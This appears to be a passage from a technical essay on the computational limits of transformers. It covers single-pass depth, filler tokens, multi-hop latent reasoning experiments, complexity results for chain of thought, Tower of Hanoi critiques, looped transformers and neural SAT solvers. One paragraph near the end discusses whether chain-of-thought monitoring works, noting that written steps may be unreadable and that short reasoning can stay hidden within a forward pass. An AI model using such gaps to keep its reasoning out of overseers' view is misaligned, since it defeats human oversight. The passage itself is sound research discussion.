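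The study is weak evidence of a computational limit, though people still cite it as evidence of one long after its models went out of date. Multiplying two numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, which TC0 circuits can do, so the depth theorems don't rule out multiplication of numbers of any length. Going from three digits by three to four by three also adds very little work. GPT-3 failed on larger problems even when the researchers had trained it to write out every step, so a shortage of layers can't be the main cause.

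Changing how a network receives its input can greatly improve its accuracy without adding layers. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Transformers given extra information about each digit's position added 100-digit numbers correctly 98 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for those without it.

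### Mathematics without working

Newer models usually write out their reasoning, so testing a single forward pass means preventing this. In late 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ran such a test with 907 mathematics problems, mostly from American middle-school competitions and Hungarian high-school ones. He gave each model ten solved examples and made it start its reply with the answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent right. When allowed to write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning first, it got 91 per cent.

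Greenblatt also had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong high-school competitor. With the problem repeated five times in the prompt, the model was right about half the time on problems rated at three to four minutes. No people were timed, so the figure is only a rough measure, but it still shows that a model can do a fair amount of useful calculation before it writes its first word.

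Repeating the problem raised the model's overall score from 45 to 51 per cent. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of meaningless Latin after the problem had the same effect. Rewording the instruction that introduced these "filler tokens" made almost no difference, so the gain seems to come from the tokens themselves. Models released before 2024 had generally shown no such benefit without special training.

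Filler gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel, and the last token can collect the results through attention. A user can therefore increase the computation a question gets by padding it with text that carries no information, whereas the argument from equal time per token assumes that the question's length determines the amount. Because filler doesn't add layers, it helps only with work that the model can do in parallel. Greenblatt's problems involved a lot of arithmetic, and his results don't show whether filler helps with anything else.

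### Recalling one fact to find another

Some questions require a model to recall several facts in sequence. To name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model must first recall that he died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on chains of two to four facts, again without written reasoning.

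| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

With four facts, every model was at or near chance. Newer models are not always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4.

The failures seem to come partly from having to recall facts from the weights. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 was perfect on chains of two and three facts and right more than three quarters of the time on chains of four. It still had to do the same number of lookups, so the number of steps doesn't fully explain the failures. Missing knowledge doesn't explain them either, because Opus 4.5 knew 99.7 per cent of the individual facts and answered 96.8 per cent of the full questions correctly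 when it could reason in writing.

One plausible reason is that particular layers store particular facts. If the layer that holds the element's name comes before the layer where Tesla's age becomes available, the model can't use the age to look up the name. A network with the same number of layers could avoid this by storing facts in several layers, but that would use more of its weights.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Both kinds of question take two lookups in sequence, so the difference must come from training.

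Models do better when the facts don't depend on each other. Greenblatt asked for sums such as the atomic number of one element plus a composer's age at death, where the model can recall all the numbers at once. Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total about three quarters of the time when adding six numbers. This pattern fits a limit on serial steps, though not one set by the number of layers alone.

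Language models' ability to combine facts in a single forward pass has improved faster than the researcher Leo Gao forecast. In January 2023 he suggested that models would still struggle with this by 2026. His test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. His harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.5 never did.

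### Sorting benchmarks by complexity class

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tried to connect such results to complexity theory. He or she compared immediate answers with written reasoning on five standard benchmarks, using three open models from 2024, and assigned each benchmark a complexity class based on the kind of calculation its questions seem to need. The hardest label was "P-complete", which describes problems in P, such as circuit evaluation, that any other problem in P can be translated into. Theorists believe these problems are inherently serial.

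The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model could write out its reasoning.

| Benchmark | Assigned class | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | P-complete | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | P-complete | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | L | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |
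| MMLU (exam questions) | TC0 | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | TC0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |

Kurtulush concludes that written reasoning helps with serial computation that is hard to do in a single forward pass and is redundant elsewhere. The contrast between mathematics and factual questions is large and convincing. The link to complexity classes is much weaker, because a class describes a problem whose inputs can grow without limit, while a benchmark has a fixed list of questions. To assign GSM8K to a class, one has to decide how its questions would grow, and different choices give different classes.

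GSM8K problems take two to eight steps. If every step in a longer version multiplied a running total by one given number and then added another, neighbouring steps could be combined in pairs, just like permutations. For example, doubling a number and adding 3, then tripling the result and subtracting 1, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 8. Eight steps would take three rounds of combining, so such a chain isn't inherently serial, even though the obvious method does one step after another. Longer problems would be P-complete only if they could encode arbitrary circuits.

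The other labels are also doubtful. Most MMLU and ARC questions test whether a model knows a fact, but Kurtulush had classed ARC questions with finding the parity of a few bits. When a second language model chose the type of calculation for each question, its choice matched the assigned type for 96 per cent of GSM8K questions but only 1.5 per cent of ARC questions. HumanEval doesn't support the conclusion either. Every problem in L has polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only with the square of log n, so theorists don't regard these problems as inherently serial. Yet written reasoning raised the largest model's score on HumanEval by 23 points, while it lowered the smallest model's by 29.

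Comparing problems within GSM8K is more informative because it doesn't rely on complexity classes. Kurtulush sorted the problems by the number of calculations in their solutions.

| Calculations in the solution | Qwen-2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen-2.5-32B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row has only 14 problems, but the fall from three calculations to four is clear. It shows that the model can't reliably chain many calculations in a single forward pass. The model may be running out of layers, but accumulating errors could also explain the fall. A model that got each calculation right 75 per cent of the time would get five in a row right only 24 per cent of the time, however many layers it had.

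The paper reports a similar decline for HumanEval, but those figures seem to contain a mistake. They average 15.9 per cent across all the problems when the largest model answers immediately. According to the paper's appendix, 15.9 per cent came from a scoring error, and the corrected figure is 62.2 per cent.

The study was inspired by a lower bound that Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved for transformers with several layers. Kurtulush calculates that this theorem applies to Qwen-2.5-7B only when the number of tokens in the prompt has more than 10³⁴ digits. The benchmark prompts have a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At that length the theorem is consistent with any score, so a failure doesn't confirm it.

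Success on short inputs doesn't refute a depth theorem either, because the theorem doesn't give the input length at which failures begin. Even if TC0 ≠ P, a 64-layer network might still evaluate every circuit with 50 levels. Experiments can establish only how well a particular model does at a particular size.

### Memorised answers and hidden reasoning

A model may also answer correctly without doing the calculation that the test is meant to measure. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name next to the answer, the United States, so often that it can respond without working out the year or the host. It might also guess the United States because that is a common answer.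 Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

Greenblatt's questions link largely unrelated facts, such as a composer's age at death and the motto of an American state. He also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time.

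Memorisation is harder to rule out for published mathematics problems. Before assembling his own collection, Greenblatt tried several popular ones, including MATH, and Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent of the problems right without written reasoning. Its score was no lower on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised many of the answers. A model that was calculating should do worse as the problems get harder, as Opus 4.5 did on Greenblatt's less familiar collection.

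Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the problems. The largest model's score when answering immediately fell from 39.9 to 30.4 per cent, so some of the original score may have come from memory. But written reasoning still raised all three models' scores by 59 to 66 points, so memorisation doesn't account for that advantage.

A model with hidden reasoning may write many tokens that the tester never sees. Researchers who run an open model on their own computers can count every forward pass, but users of a commercial model depend on the company's settings. Xu and colleagues used OpenAI's setting to turn off GPT-5.4's reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro has no such setting, so Greenblatt supplied the beginning of its reply and counted every response that contained reasoning as wrong.

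The service that connected Greenblatt to Gemini might still have failed to report some of the model's reasoning. He put the chance that this greatly inflated Gemini's scores at slightly under 10 per cent. He limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the results. Gemini also stayed near chance on chains of four facts, which would be surprising if it had been doing unreported reasoning.

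## What writing out the steps adds

Greenblatt kept replies short because every extra token is another forward pass. Without that limit, a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it can write more for one question than for another of the same length. The argument from equal time per token therefore applies to a single pass but not to a model that reasons in writing.

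### From fixed time per token to variable time per problem

LeCun described the computation behind an answer as the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens. When a model writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens depends on the problem. Formulas E and H are equally long, but backtracking sets variables three times on E and 14 times on H. A transformer that writes one token each time it sets a variable and stops at the first solution therefore runs nearly five times as many passes on H.

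The extra passes also add serial steps. Within a pass, information only moves up through the layers. Layer 50 can use what layer 49 computed at an earlier token, but layer 3 can get that result only through a written token. The top layer determines the token, which then enters the bottom of the next pass so that every layer can process it. In a network with L layers, T tokens therefore allow about T × L serial steps.

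To compose a list of permutations, for example, a model can write down the current arrangement after each one. Each step is then a single composition, so a network with only a few layers can handle any list that fits in its context window.

Repeated SHA-1 works the same way. The 100-layer network in the earlier example can compute one hash per pass. If it writes out each hash as 40 characters, it never has to compute more than one at a time. At one token per character, it reaches the 500th hash after 20,000 tokens. This repeats a lot of work, because the network recalculates the whole hash for every character, but the model in Marcus's example could now complete the sentence.

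### One token per gate

Li and colleagues used this idea to prove that a transformer can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. It writes the value of one gate per token, in an order that puts every gate after its inputs. The vector for each position encodes the type of the next gate and the two positions that hold its inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward step computes "and", "or" or "not", and the network writes the result.

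Suppose a circuit with inputs x and y computes "y and not x". If x is 0 and y is 1, the network reads 0 and 1, writes 1 for "not x", and then writes 1 for the "and" gate, which is the answer. To evaluate a circuit with a thousand levels, the network needs more tokens but no more layers.

The construction assumes that someone has already encoded the circuit in the position vectors. Li and colleagues allow a different set of vectors for each input length, so the problems their transformers can solve with polynomially many tokens are exactly those in P/poly.

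A very short piece of reasoning adds much less. If a model writes 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, there are 1,048,576 possible texts, and a circuit can check them all in parallel. For each text, the circuit tests whether the model would produce every token given the ones before it, and exactly one text passes. This takes only slightly more depth than a single pass. If the number of tokens grows with log n, the number of possible texts is polynomial in n. Li and colleagues conclude that constant-precision transformers with this many tokens can still solve only problems in AC0, the same limit that applies to a single pass.

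### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial budgets

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer with the same weights at every input length can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine is the standard formal model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the direction it moved on each tape. To read a tape cell, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks for the latest token that records a write to that cell.

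In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in about t² + n² steps, where n is the input length. The terms are squared because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. If t is polynomial in n, so is the number of steps. Together, the two simulations show that transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens solve exactly the problems in P.

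| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | only problems in L |
| proportional to n | permutation composition and every other regular language, but nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Composing permutations of five objects qualifies because the machine needs only 120 states, one per arrangement. A polynomial number of written steps is also enough to evaluate circuits and to solve the 3-SAT formulas that unit propagation solves without backtracking. Written reasoning therefore removes the depth limit for every problem in P, although some of these problems take far too many steps to solve in practice.

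The constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling vectors between layers. They show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, states that transformers with no limit on the number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any polynomial budget of at least n tokens, transformers can solve more problems if the budget is raised to a slightly higher power. Their proof is by contradiction. If transformers could solve the same problems with n tokens as with n^1.1, padding the inputs with blank symbols would show that n^1.1 and n^1.2 tokens are also equivalent, and so on up to n⁹. But the simulations by Turing machines, combined with the time hierarchy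 theorem, already imply that transformers can solve more problems with n⁹ tokens than with n.

This is a sound version of what Sikka and Sikka tried to prove, extended to models that reason in writing. For every fixed polynomial budget, there is some problem that a model can't solve within that budget but can solve with a slightly larger one. Like the time hierarchy theorem, though, the result doesn't show that any familiar task is one of these problems.

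### Small transformers that write their steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, using up to a million batches of 64 new examples. Some networks had to answer immediately, while others learned to write out the intermediate results first. The researchers also tested whether written steps help only because they give the network more information during training. They trained other networks to predict the intermediate results at matching positions in the input, but these networks could not write the results down and read them back.

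On permutations, networks that couldn't write out their steps were right about 20 per cent of the time in most settings, no better than guessing one of five digits. Only the networks that wrote out their steps did well. On repeated squaring, one layer was enough when the network wrote out its steps. Written steps also gave the best results on circuit evaluation, and across the three tasks they helped shallow networks most. A network that wrote out its steps was counted as correct only if it predicted every intermediate token correctly.

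These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the other networks had too few layers to solve the tasks by any method. Six rounds of pairing are enough to combine 64 permutations, so the failures on short lists may have occurred because training didn't produce a method that works. The squaring task also used a prime modulus below 1,000, and knowing that a modulus is prime makes the shortcut described earlier possible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't fully meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe the problem is serial.

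### How many tokens a problem needs

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for several problems, the number of tokens a transformer writes while reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions and applies to a model in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring token instead of averaging over many.

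| Problem | Tokens needed, up to constant factors | A method that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | write the parity after each bit |
| Middle digit of the product of two N-bit numbers | at least N | a Fourier-transform method with about N·log N tokens |
| Median of N numbers | N | list the lower half in order |
| Whether a path connects two of V points in a graph with E links | E·log V | breadth-first search |

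The proof for parity fixes a small share of the input bits so that every head attends to them. Each vector in the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, however long the input is, so fixing those few as well determines the next written token. If the number of tokens grew more slowly than N, one could fix all of them, and therefore the answer, while leaving most of the input free to change. But changing any single bit reverses the parity, so the number of tokens can't grow more slowly than N.

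In their experiments, transformers learned parity on strings of up to 500 bits when they wrote the running parity after every bit, and still succeeded when they wrote it after only about every third bit. On random graphs with 5 to 35 points, networks that wrote out their search were perfectly accurate, while networks that answered immediately did no better than chance on all but very small graphs. When DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two reasoning models of the time, worked on parity and multiplication, the length of the text they wrote also grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

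The bounds depend on the hard-attention model, since parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter reasoning. The bounds also apply to worst cases on long inputs, so they don't conflict with the single-pass graph search that Saparov and colleagues found.

Other bounds show how tokens can make up for missing layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide. A transformer that writes no tokens can follow them with ⌊log₂k⌋ + 2 layers. For 1,000 hops, that means at least 1,000 tokens with one layer, or no tokens with 11 layers. In their experiments, each additional layer roughly doubled the number of hops that trained transformers could follow, up to 16 hops with six layers.

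*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) shows that one layer of hard attention needs exactly k written steps to compose k functions. For one layer of ordinary attention, Peng and colleagues proved a bound on the number of steps that grows with the square root of the number of facts in each list, if the layer's size and precision stay fixed. Current models have dozens of layers, so these one-layer bounds don't apply to them directly.

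The content of the tokens also matters. A row of dots, like the filler in Greenblatt's tests, allows more parallel work but doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Amiri and colleagues proved that, for parity under hard attention, no polynomial number of dots is enough, although N informative tokens are. In their experiments, dots also helped much less than informative tokens.

### Hard formulas and full context windows

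Written reasoning removes the limit on serial steps, but if P ≠ NP, the hardest 3-SAT formulas still need more than polynomially many tokens.

The context window sets a limit too. Pan and colleagues proved a bound on the number of tokens their backtracking transformer needs, and by that bound a window of a million tokens is enough for formulas with up to 15 variables. They observed a much lower limit on random formulas, and if it continued to hold, the same window would be enough for about 124 variables. In either case, a large enough formula would need more tokens than a fixed window holds.

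### The length of a successful search

In *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that written search goes beyond P when the prompt includes a worked example of a search with backtracking. They claim that a transformer given such a prompt can solve exactly the problems in NP if it writes polynomially many tokens, and those in NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates, if it writes exponentially many.

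The claim about NP depends on counting only the tokens that lead to a solution. On formula H, only three of the search's 14 settings belong to the successful path, and the gap can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to an appendix to the paper, the bound covers the accepting path, "not necessarily the full exploration". By definition, every solvable instance of an NP problem has a short successful path, but its existence doesn't help a model find it.

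The proof also uses two definitions of which text counts. It leaves out failed attempts when showing that NP problems are solvable. But when showing that nothing beyond NP is solvable, it has a checker recompute each token from the ones before it, which works only if the text includes everything the model wrote. If all of that text counts, the checker could generate it itself, so the problem would be in P. By Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, P would therefore equal NP if the model could solve every NP problem with polynomially many tokens in total, with or without a worked example in the prompt.

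Models that write exponentially many tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in exponential time, as the paper also claims, but nobody could run them on large inputs.

The experiments are more useful. Xia and colleagues gave two models from 2025 difficult planning problems and instances of Vertex Cover, the NP-hard problem of choosing a few points in a graph so that every link touches at least one of them. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved.

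| Prompt | Reasoning mode | Claude 3.7, Vertex Cover | Claude 3.7, trip planning | Qwen3, trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved examples | on | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Worked depth-first search | off | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Worked depth-first search | on | 31 | 40 | 30 |

The models seem to need both a search method and room to carry it out. The results show that earlier tests understated what these models could do, but solving 31 of 100 instances of one size is not evidence of which complexity class a model belongs to. Qwen3 solved at most two of the Vertex Cover problems under any condition.

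### Why Sikka and Sikka think reasoning doesn't help

Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models are exempt from their theorem. One is that each token still comes from the same basic operation, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that operation provides. The other is that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks.

An algorithm can always be broken into steps small enough for a single forward pass, so the objection about single steps fails. Li and colleagues' proof requires the model to compute only one gate per token, and Merrill and Sabharwal's requires only one step of a Turing machine. A model may fail to find a suitable breakdown, but the limit on computation per token doesn't rule one out.

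The objection about the number of tokens is sometimes correct. Held–Karp for 20 cities computes about five million path lengths, so writing them all down would overflow a million-token window even at one token each. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices takes far fewer tokens, because the model can compute each entry within a pass or a few passes and write down only the 10,000 results. Whether the token budget is large enough depends on the size of the problem and how much the model computes per token, not on whether the task takes n³ steps.

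### Towers of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the best known of these, the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. With eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, and with ten it came within about the first 100 moves.

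The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to move out of the way, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Eight disks take 255 moves, and 15 take 32,767.

The Tower of Hanoi requires no search. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always going round in the same direction. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Sikka and Sikka are right that the puzzle takes exponential time, but it does so only because the answer is exponentially long. The model also doesn't need to perform many serial steps in a single pass, since it writes down every move.

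The Apple researchers point out that the models failed well before they ran out of context, so running out of context does not explain the failures at seven or eight disks. Accumulating errors are another possible explanation. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks in 73 per cent of attempts, seven in 28 per cent, eight in 8 per cent and ten almost never. A constant error rate can therefore produce a sudden collapse. The collapse shows that the models were unreliable over long calculations, which is a real weakness, but it does not show that they had reached a limit on the complexity of their reasoning.

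The models also wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, which the Apple researchers took as a sign of a deeper limitation. When someone else repeated the Hanoi test with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would be too long, gave the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong answer without working through the moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes another flaw in the tests, which included unsolvable versions of River Crossing, a puzzle in which a group has to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions.

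*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. They could therefore express the method as code, although this program is a common textbook exercise that was probably in their training data. The test didn't measure whether they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves.

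### Programs and checkers

If a model can run the program it writes, it doesn't have to carry out the moves itself. An ordinary computer produces the 32,767 moves in well under a second, and the model uses tokens only to describe the method and read the result. The same applies to Held–Karp and repeated SHA-1. It also applies to the problems for which Amiri and colleagues proved lower bounds, and they suggest tools as one way around those bounds. A model can also translate a problem into a formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which can search far more assignments than would fit in a context window.

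If P ≠ NP, these tools can't solve every formula efficiently either, but that limit applies to all computers, not just transformers.

An outside checker helps in a different way, by letting a system generate many proposals and accept only a correct one. Checking a proposed vertex cover only requires looking at each link once. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 44 attempts are enough to find a solution with 99 per cent probability. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. Xia and colleagues allowed three attempts at each problem and counted the best, as a perfect checker would. With the worked search and reasoning mode off, this raised Claude 3.7's score on Vertex Cover only from 1 to 4 per cent.

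A checker can provide the guarantee that Kambhampati asks for, at least when the answer comes with a short proof. It can't make up for a model that almost never proposes a correct solution, and rejecting every proposal doesn't prove that no solution exists.

### Whether the reasoning has to be readable

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that sufficiently long serial tasks force a transformer to use its written reasoning as working memory, which gives people a chance to monitor it. The theorems support the claim that the model has to write out steps, since a long enough chain of dependent steps doesn't fit into a fixed number of layers. They don't imply that people can understand what it writes. Li and colleagues' transformer, for example, writes only zeros and ones, which a reader can't interpret without knowing the circuit. A model can also do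 a fair amount of reasoning within each pass, so shorter calculations may not appear in the text.

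## Extra internal steps

A network can also take extra steps without producing tokens. In a looped transformer, a block of layers runs several times before the network produces a token, and each run starts from the vectors produced by the previous one. A block of L layers that runs R times adds R × L serial steps but needs only the weights of L layers. A loop can also pass on much more information than a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits.

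### Learned stopping rules

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that learns how many steps to take. A recurrent network normally updates its internal state once for each item it reads. Graves's network can update several times, and after each update it computes a halting value between 0 and 1. It moves on to the next item once these values add up to nearly 1. With values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 it stops after three updates, and with a first value of 0.995 it stops after one. Training slightly penalizes every extra update, so that the network learns to use more of them only where they improve the answer.

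In 2018 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues combined this rule with attention in the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Each token has its own halting values. When a token stops, its vector no longer changes, but other tokens can still attend to it. The loop ends when every token has stopped or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Because tokens can stop at different steps, the argument from equal time per token doesn't apply to such a network.

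### Loops add depth and blank tokens add width

The number of loops can also depend on the length of the input. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers that repeat a block log₂n times, rounded up, where n is the size of the problem. They proved that such a transformer can compose permutations and decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, with the same weights for every n. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either for every n.

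Their method for finding paths in a graph with n points takes as input a table of n² entries showing which points are directly linked, followed by n³ blank "padding" tokens, one for each choice of three points i, k and j. In each round, the network uses the token for i, k and j to check whether it has already found a path from i to k and one from k to j. If any k works, the network records a path from i to j. Each round doubles the length of the paths it can find, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points.

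The padding tokens let the model run many checks at once, and the loops let each round of checks build on the last. Padding can't replace the loops because, like the filler in Greenblatt's tests, it adds no serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) works out what each adds for an idealised form of attention.

| Padding tokens | Loops | What the transformer can solve |
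|---|---|---|
| none | fixed number | only problems in TC0 |
| any polynomial in n | fixed number | exactly the problems in TC0 |
| any polynomial in n | proportional to log n | exactly the problems in TC1 |
| any polynomial in n | proportional to (log n)ᵈ | exactly the problems in TCᵈ |
| any polynomial in n | any fixed power of log n | exactly the problems in NC |

TCᵈ is defined like TC⁰, except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to (log n)ᵈ. NC is the union of all these classes and contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

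Padding was already known not to take a transformer beyond TC0, and the result in the second row settles whether it is enough for every problem in TC0, a question from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). In that paper, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to use strings of dots as padding. With the dots, the networks solved a version of 3SUM that they couldn't solve when they had to answer immediately, though learning to use the dots took specially designed training data. 3SUM suits padding well because a separate blank token can check each group of three numbers, independently of the others. For 100 numbers, that takes at most a million tokens.

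Looping also adds more computational power than writing the same number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes about log n tokens stays within TC0, while about log n loops are enough for graph connectivity. But if NC ≠ P, no number of loops bounded by a fixed power of log n is enough for circuit evaluation. Under the same assumption, it is also not enough for 3-SAT formulas in which each clause has at most one literal without a negation, even though unit propagation decides these without search. A transformer that writes out reasoning of polynomial length can solve both problems.

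### Layers for a list of permutations

The theorems also show how many layers are enough for an ordinary transformer, since one with enough layers can do whatever a looped one does in a limited number of loops. Combining permutations in pairs takes one more round each time the list doubles in length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which allows for details of real architectures such as normalisation, each round takes four layers, and five more follow the last round. So 32 layers are enough for 64 permutations, and 80 are enough for 262,144. A better construction might need fewer.

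For graph connectivity, padding limits the size of the graph before depth does. 32 layers are enough for 128 points, but the padding would take about 2.1 million blank tokens, and a context window of a million tokens can hold the padding for only 99 points. 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, but the padding would take about 10²⁸ tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on lists of up to 1,024 permutations. They measured the longest list that each network could handle with at least 95 per cent accuracy. For networks with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. For six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to the fitted formulas, 24 layers are enough for about 310 permutations, and a six-layer network would need a width above 10¹⁴ to match that. This extrapolates far beyond the tested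 widths of up to 1,024, but it shows that width is a poor substitute for depth on this task.

### Iterating on random formulas

If P ≠ NP, a polynomial number of loops can't solve every formula, but it might help on typical ones. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni et al., 2026) tests this with graph neural networks, which resemble looped transformers. Such a network keeps a vector for every literal and every clause of a formula. In each iteration, it passes messages from literals to their clauses and from clauses to their literals, using the same weights every time.

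The test formulas were random. A large random 3-SAT formula almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never if it has more. The hard formulas lie close to this threshold. Skenderi and colleagues trained the networks on formulas with 16 to 256 variables and ran one of them, NeuroSAT, for 32 iterations, for 512, and for two per variable. They concluded that the number of iterations has to grow with the size of the formula, or performance deteriorates. Up to 256 variables, two iterations per variable worked as well as 512, even though that gave the smallest formulas only 32.

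The next table compares two networks, each run for two iterations per variable, with two classical methods that start from a random assignment and change one variable at a time. The percentages cover formulas, many of them easy, that have up to 256 variables and that at least one solver could solve. The "limit" is the estimated number of clauses per variable at which a solver's success rate on very large formulas drops from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero.

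| Solver | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | 3-SAT limit | 4-SAT limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | 8.1 or less |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Solutions usually exist up to | | | 4.27 | 9.93 |

On very large 3-SAT formulas with four clauses per variable, Focused Metropolis Search should nearly always find a solution, while NeuroSAT should almost never find one. The classical method was also faster, averaging 1.8 seconds on formulas with 1,024 variables and 4.1 clauses per variable, compared with 14.6 seconds for NeuroSAT and 134 seconds for QuerySAT.

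The solvers in this comparison don't take the same number of serial steps. On a formula with 256 variables, Focused Metropolis Search may try up to 6.6 million changes in sequence, while the networks run for 512 iterations, each of which does far more work in parallel. The networks were also tested on formulas larger than any they had trained on, so their poor results on large formulas may come from what they learned rather than from too few iterations. None of these solvers can prove that a formula has no solution.

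### Steps guided by an energy

QuerySAT is a small example of energy-based inference, the design LeCun favours. In each iteration, the network proposes a value between 0 and 1 for every variable. It then receives the proposal's energy and the slope of that energy, which indicates how to lower the energy fastest, and uses both in the next iteration.

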